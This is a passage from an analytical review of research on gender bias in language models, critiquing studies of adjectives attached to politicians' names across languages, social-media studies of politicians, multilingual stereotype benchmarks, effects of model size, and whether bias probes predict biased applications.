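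The paper also lists French, with English, as a language in which words for men were often more negative than words for women. Its figures for French show the opposite, 33.4 per cent negative for men and 38.9 for women. The authors may have been looking at the positive shift for French men, but that only means the words for men are more negative in French than in Arabic, the baseline language.

The result for English needs some caution. English is the exception among the seven languages, but the researchers also used 20 adjectives per name for it instead of 100, and an existing sentiment lexicon instead of a newly combined one. Many of the words listed as negative for men are not negative. The top ten in the English-only models include "fascist" and "tragic", but also "american", "first", "undergraduate" and "great". Stańczak and colleagues explain that neutral words enter the negative list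 because deviations for men are low. They attribute the overall difference more to a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved", than to hostility towards men.

The method may also partly explain why Chinese shows almost no difference. Multilingual BERT produced only 53 different adjectives for all the Chinese names, the same number for women and men, which leaves little room for a difference when comparing the top 100 for each gender. In Hindi, the two versions of the model produced 85 and 30 different adjectives.

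The lexicons also vary in quality. The team tested them by using them to classify whole texts as positive or negative. The French lexicon scored 72.8 out of 100, against 97.4 for a program trained on labelled examples, while the Arabic lexicon scored slightly higher than its trained counterpart. The team argues that these scores understate the lexicons' accuracy because single words are easier to classify than whole texts. Even so, comparing women and men within a language is safer than comparing languages, because both genders are then scored with the same lexicon.

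The authors describe their results as the models' "stance" towards politicians, meaning whether the generated text is for or against them. But the study measures the sentiment of words that models place next to names, and inferring stance from that sentiment is an assumption. The authors note that the two differ, since people can support someone in negative language. A single adjective is even less informative. For example, the negative words for men in Spanish include *muerto* ("dead") and *enfermo* ("ill"), which may simply be true of politicians born early in the last century.

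### Model size and model family

Stańczak and colleagues found no tendency for larger language models to be more biased, although earlier research with StereoSet had found one. Among the multilingual models, using a "large" version changed the share of negative words by less than one percentage point for either gender. The only significant change was a fall of 1.3 points in the share of positive words for men.

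These models ranged from 110 million to 570 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Within a family, the large version was only two or three times the size of the small one, which is a narrow range for studying the effect of size.

The English-only models allow a wider comparison, but their results are less consistent. ALBERT-xxlarge has 223 million parameters, about twenty times as many as ALBERT-base. Its larger size is estimated to raise the share of negative words by 10.4 points for men, which is statistically significant, and by 1.2 points for women, which is not. In ALBERT-base, 39.0 per cent of the words for men and 28.4 per cent of those for women are negative. Adding the effects of size gives 49.4 and 29.6 per cent, so the gap nearly doubles, from about 11 points to 20.

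This fits poorly with the statement that larger models have similar biases to smaller ones, especially as the study counts any systematic difference between the genders as bias. But it concerns a single model, since no other family has an xxlarge version. In the "large" English models, the gap narrows instead, with 3.5 points more negative words for women and no change for men. The analysis also tested the words for each gender separately, not whether the gap itself grows with size. The evidence therefore shows no consistent trend, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size.

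The choice of model family made a larger difference. By the same estimates, 49.7 per cent of the words for men and 37.0 per cent of those for women are negative in the base version of XLNet. In RoBERTa the figures are almost equal, at 29.8 and 28.5 per cent. The authors cannot tell whether the design of the models or their training text causes this, because the families differ in both. BERT and ALBERT share training text and have very similar scores, so the text may matter more. Testing this properly would require training one design on several collections of text.

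## Checking the result: other evidence, other languages and newer models

The politicians study relied heavily on the share of negative words that models produce for women and men. Augenstein and her colleagues had also studied what people write about politicians, using several measures, and the sentiment measure revealed very little.

### Politicians on Reddit

In *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) collected comments written between July 2018 and December 2019 in 24 Reddit forums. The 10,487,742 comments give 13,795,685 data points, because each comment counts once for every politician it mentions. Almost nine in ten concern politicians born in the United States.

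The team looked for bias in five things: how much attention politicians get, whom commenters mention them with, what commenters call them, how favourable the comments are, and which words describe them. Attention was roughly equal once the team allowed for the shortage of women in politics, with commenters mentioning 6.5 per cent of the female politicians on Wikidata and 6.2 per cent of the male ones. Commenters also mentioned women alongside other politicians, of either gender, more often than chance would predict. Sentiment hardly differed, with the words in comments about men averaging 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1 and those in comments about women averaging 0.314.

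Commenters used only the surname in 70 per cent of references to men but 22 per cent of references to women. They used only the first name in 25 per cent of references to women and 2 per cent of references to men. The odds of a reference using only the surname (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 8.14 times as high for men as for women. The odds of it using only the first name were 15.24 times as high for women as for men.

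Some of this may have causes other than bias. Commenters may write "Hillary", for example, because "Clinton" could also mean Bill. Every mention counts, so a few famous women have a large effect on the result. The pattern remained when the team removed all comments about Donald Trump. The software that matched names to politicians identified the right woman in only half of a hand-labelled sample. If it mostly missed women whom commenters called by a common first name, the real gap is larger than measured.

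To find the words typical of each gender, the team modified pointwise mutual information (PMI) to count how many different politicians a word describes. Ordinary PMI had put "Somalian" and "Cherokee" at the top of the women's list because commenters used them so often about Ilhan Omar and Elizabeth Warren, and the change removed both from the top. Volunteers then sorted the 100 most typical words for each gender by topic. Nineteen of the women's words concerned the body, compared with three of the men's, and another thirteen concerned clothing or family, compared with none of the men's. Twenty of the men's words concerned work or political beliefs, compared with seven of the women's. The two lists did not differ significantly in how many words were negative.

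### Ambassadors on Twitter

In *Invisible Women in Digital Diplomacy*, Golovchenko, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) studied 1,960 ambassadors from 164 countries and 458,932 replies to their tweets in 65 languages. The share of negative replies was 0.37 percentage points lower for women than for men, and most replies to either gender were about diplomacy. But women's tweets were much less visible, receiving 66.4 per cent fewer retweets on average. The gap shrank to between 36 and 46 per cent when the team allowed for how often ambassadors tweeted, how prestigious their posting was, and which country had sent or received them. Differences in seniority or in what the ambassadors tweeted about, among others, might explain part of the rest.

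The finding on negativity also has a weakness. The team classified replies with a version of XLM-RoBERTa, one of the model families that the politicians study tested for bias. Its developers had trained this version to judge sentiment in only eight languages, so it may have missed insults in some of the other 57 languages.

Golovchenko and colleagues repeat the survey's warning that sentiment detects only hostile bias, a limit that also applies to the results on models. Multilingual BERT gave women and men almost equal shares of negative words in Chinese, but this does not show that it treats them equally. Similarly, the larger share of negative words for men in English does not show that models respect women more. The lists of words are better evidence than the percentages, but they cannot reveal a bias like the missing retweets. The politicians study supplied every name, so it could not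 detect a model that seldom mentions women unprompted.

### Czech, Slovak and Polish models

In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023) tested one masked model for each of three West Slavic languages. They used 923 templates, such as "The woman is a BLANK". Most came from a Scandinavian study and were machine-translated, then checked by a native speaker. The team wrote the other 173. They measured the share of completions that appear in HurtLex, a lexicon of hurtful words.

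With the 20 most probable words for each translated template, the Czech model produced hurtful completions 11.8 per cent of the time for men and 9.3 per cent for women. The Slovak figures were 10.1 and 7.3 per cent. In Polish the rates were nearly equal, at 10.2 per cent for men and 10.3 for women, and with only the top five words the rate was higher for women, at 11.3 per cent against 10.0 for men. The abstract's claim that all three models produce more hurtful words for men is therefore wrong. Many of the hurtful words for men concern violence, death or sickness, so they need not express contempt. The lexicon is also poor, since a native speaker recognised only 2,231 of its 3,015 Czech entries as Czech words.

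The team also tried multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa but abandoned them. For the Slovak version of "The woman is a", multilingual BERT produced the fragments "dr", "sv" and "sp". This raises a concern about the politicians study, which relied on multilingual models for every language except English, because the output of a model that cannot finish a simple sentence in a language is questionable evidence of that language's stereotypes. However, the study discarded such fragments, and the models may well be better at Spanish or French than at Slovak.

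### Does grammar choose the adjective?

In 2000, Boroditsky and Schmidt reported that German speakers described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives and Spanish speakers with masculine ones. The word for bridge is feminine in German (*Brücke*) and masculine in Spanish (*puente*). Later studies failed to replicate the result. If grammar did have this effect, some of the "feminine" adjectives that models produce in gendered languages might have little to do with attitudes to women.

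Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, examined the question using nouns for inanimate things in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish Wikipedia text. A noun's meaning can affect both its gender and the adjectives people use with it, which would link gender and adjectives even if neither influenced the other. The team therefore built a statistical model to estimate which adjectives people would use with a noun if it kept its meaning but changed its gender.

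They measured the link in bits, as how much knowing the gender reduces uncertainty about the adjective. It fell from between 0.24 and 0.55 bits to below 0.001 in every language when they controlled for meaning. The abstract calls the remaining effect insignificant, although the results show a statistically significant difference from a model trained on shuffled genders in all five languages.

The team represented meaning with vectors, and the vectors that agreed least with human judgements, one of two Polish sets, gave the smallest effect of all. This is odd, because bad vectors control for little and so should leave much of the link in place. The method may be shrinking the estimate for some other reason.

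If the result holds, grammar alone is unlikely to explain why models use *bonito* for female politicians in Spanish. But the study examined how people write about objects, not how models describe people. It also does not address the simpler problem of stray feminine endings.

### From filling gaps to writing text

All the models in these tests by Augenstein's group were masked models. A chat model such as GPT-5 writes from left to right, so it would have to fill the gap in "BLANK Angela Merkel" before reaching the name. A researcher could put the name first, as in "Angela Merkel is", but the politicians study avoided full sentences because their wording influences the answer.

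Instructing a chat model to fill the gap creates a different problem, because developers train these models further to follow instructions and avoid offensive replies. A polite adjective may reflect that training more than the model's underlying associations. People also use chat models to write letters and summaries, where bias can appear in the tone or in what the text leaves out. *StereoTales* (2026) similarly distinguishes template tests, which check for stereotypes that researchers have listed beforehand, from open-ended writing, which can expose unlisted ones.

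Researchers have mostly worked around this in two ways. Some compare the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences, which requires a model whose probabilities are accessible. Others vary the gender in a request and compare the replies.

### Does bias still vary by language?

In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in 30 European languages. They translated 3,565 English sentences expressing 16 stereotypes, such as "I am emotional", which in Slovak is *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. Where a language does not mark the speaker's gender, they added "he said" or "she said".

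For each pair, they adjusted the two probabilities for sentence length and calculated the masculine version's share of the total. (The published formula subtracts in the wrong order and would give the feminine share.) They then divided the average share for male stereotypes by the average for female ones, which prevents a general preference for masculine forms from counting as a stereotype. A score of 1 means no stereotyping. Averages of 0.60 and 0.50, for example, would give a score of 1.2.

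Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across models and languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. This resembles what Hoyle and colleagues found in books. Some of the consistency comes from the design, since a test that translates one list of stereotypes cannot detect those specific to Latvia or Malta. Scores tended to be lower in languages that a model does not officially support, so a low score may mean that the model handles the language poorly.

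*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises EuroGEST for treating grammatical gender as if it were a person's gender. The objection seems weaker here than for nouns like "bridge", because in languages with grammatical gender, the adjective's ending in "I am emotional" depends on who is speaking. The test in *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses two blanks so that grammatical agreement cannot reveal the expected answer. Its 12,000 items come from posts written in English, Spanish, French and German, so the wording is natural, but differences in scores are not purely effects of language.

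The SHADES dataset extends further beyond Europe. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) describes it as containing 728 statements in 16 languages, with notes on where people recognise each as a stereotype, across 37 regions. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses stereotypes from SHADES, on gender and other traits, to estimate where differences in scores come from. Language accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variation and the choice of model for 4.4 per cent. About 65 per cent was not explained by language, model, type of bias or any combination of them. Much of the variation thus seems to depend on the particular statement and its wording, which is a reason to distrust rankings of languages based on a few templates.

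Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, took the second approach. They told each of six chat models that it had just hired a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had it fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about that person. The table shows how much more emotional the models rated women than men, in standard deviations. The last row shows the difference between how women and men in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong described themselves.

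| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that American models stereotype far more than the local population when prompted in Asian languages. Claude's figure in Korean is five times the human one, but that is partly because the human differences are smaller in Asia. The effect of language also varied by model. GPT and Gemini stereotyped more in English than in any other language tested, while Claude stereotyped least in English.

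The comparison with people also needs care, as the authors partly acknowledge. People described themselves, while the models guessed about a stranger. The human figures are also relative to how much people differ from one another, while the models' figures are relative to how much one model's answers vary between runs, so a model that gives nearly the same answers every time will get a high figure from a small difference.

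Augenstein's own recent work found more agreement between languages. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 chat models to write persuasive messages to recipients such as "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". Another model, GPT-4o, compared each pair of replies in 19 respects. All 13 models tended to write more warmly and politely to women and more directly to men. Human readers noticed the same difference in texts from the one model they checked.

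The team then had GPT-5 mini reply in 15 other languages. The pattern mostly persisted, though its strength varied, and it was stronger in Chinese than in any other language except English. This suggests that the stereotype is widespread, but the evidence comes from one model, and the team kept the requests in English, so the replies may reflect an English-language stereotype. Testing requests in each language would show whether they do.

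### Newer models and politicians

Newer models are not all biased in the same direction. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten recent models childlike sentences about dolls, action figures and similar topics, and asked them to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed "boyish" sentences to girls more often than "girlish" ones to boys. Three models did the opposite, and five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. These five still relied on stereotypes. GPT-5.5, for example, chose the stereotypical gender about nine times in ten for both kinds of sentence.

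The same models also rated whether it is acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 rated torturing a man 5.44 on average and torturing a woman 1.22. DeepSeek V4-Flash rated every version 7. A single score for "gender bias in chat models" would not show such differences between models.

Recent work on politicians uses different tasks from the 2023 study. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models speeches from the European Parliament. The models often mistook female members for men and predicted women's votes less accurately. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) traces many of the errors to stereotypes about style and subject. Models took firm or technical language as a sign that the speaker was male, and they linked economic regulation and migration to men but human rights to women. This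 resembles the Reddit finding that people mention work more when describing male politicians. These results don't show which adjectives a current chat model would attach to 250,000 names.

### Does bias grow with size?

The politicians study found no consistent effect of model size, but its largest model had only 570 million parameters. Rowe and colleagues compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as well as several other model families. Stereotyping increased with size in every family. They suggest that larger models are better at learning patterns in text, including stereotypes. Further training to follow instructions did not reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it.

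Other results are less clear. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was about as biased as an older model with 6 billion. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), models guessed people's gender from their social circumstances, and the smaller versions generally relied more on stereotypes.

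The form of the test may explain some of the disagreement. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measures the correlation between model size and gender bias on five datasets. The correlation was significant on three datasets (0.69 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) when the test put the groups side by side, but on only one when models judged each group alone. The politicians study presented one name at a time, which may be another reason it found no trend. EuroGEST does not fit this explanation well, because its models also process each sentence separately. The best current evidence is that larger models often stereotype more in some tests, but there is no general rule.

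### Do probe scores predict unfair treatment?

Augenstein argues that biased models lead to biased applications, which can be true even if a probe cannot predict exactly what an application will do. But anyone who uses a probe to warn about a particular application needs the probe's results to predict that application's behavior at least to some degree.

The classic evidence against a reliable link between bias inside models and bias in applications comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. In 2021 they compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across settings, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts. The 2026 paper also concludes that a model's associations are an unreliable guide to bias in its decisions. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) likewise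 treats measures of internal bias as insufficient for predicting outputs.

The older result may not apply to current models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early studies used static word embeddings and tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Some later studies found stronger links when prompting a model instead of retraining it for a task.

Earlier researchers had usually measured bias in the model one way and bias in the application another, so when they found no correlation, the difference in measures might have been the only reason. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), the most direct challenge to such findings, uses the same measure for both and shows that bias in the original model can carry over to prompted tasks. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports that an internal measure has a correlation close to 1 with one measure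 of biased output on two Gemma 2 models.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because bias can carry over from a model to its uses even if most probes are bad at predicting where and how much. A probe that closely resembles the task will probably predict better, but the more it resembles the task, the more it becomes a test of the task itself. A probe that looks at adjectives next to politicians' names, for example, is very different from the task of ranking job applicants.

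Testing models on the task itself is safer, but testing in one language is not enough. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reports such a test of eleven models. Changing the gender of a person in the scenario shifted the models' decisions about twice as much in Mandarin as in English. The scenarios with the largest gender differences in one language often did not have the largest in the other (the correlation was only 0.295). For violent events in progress, none of the models showed any bias in either language.
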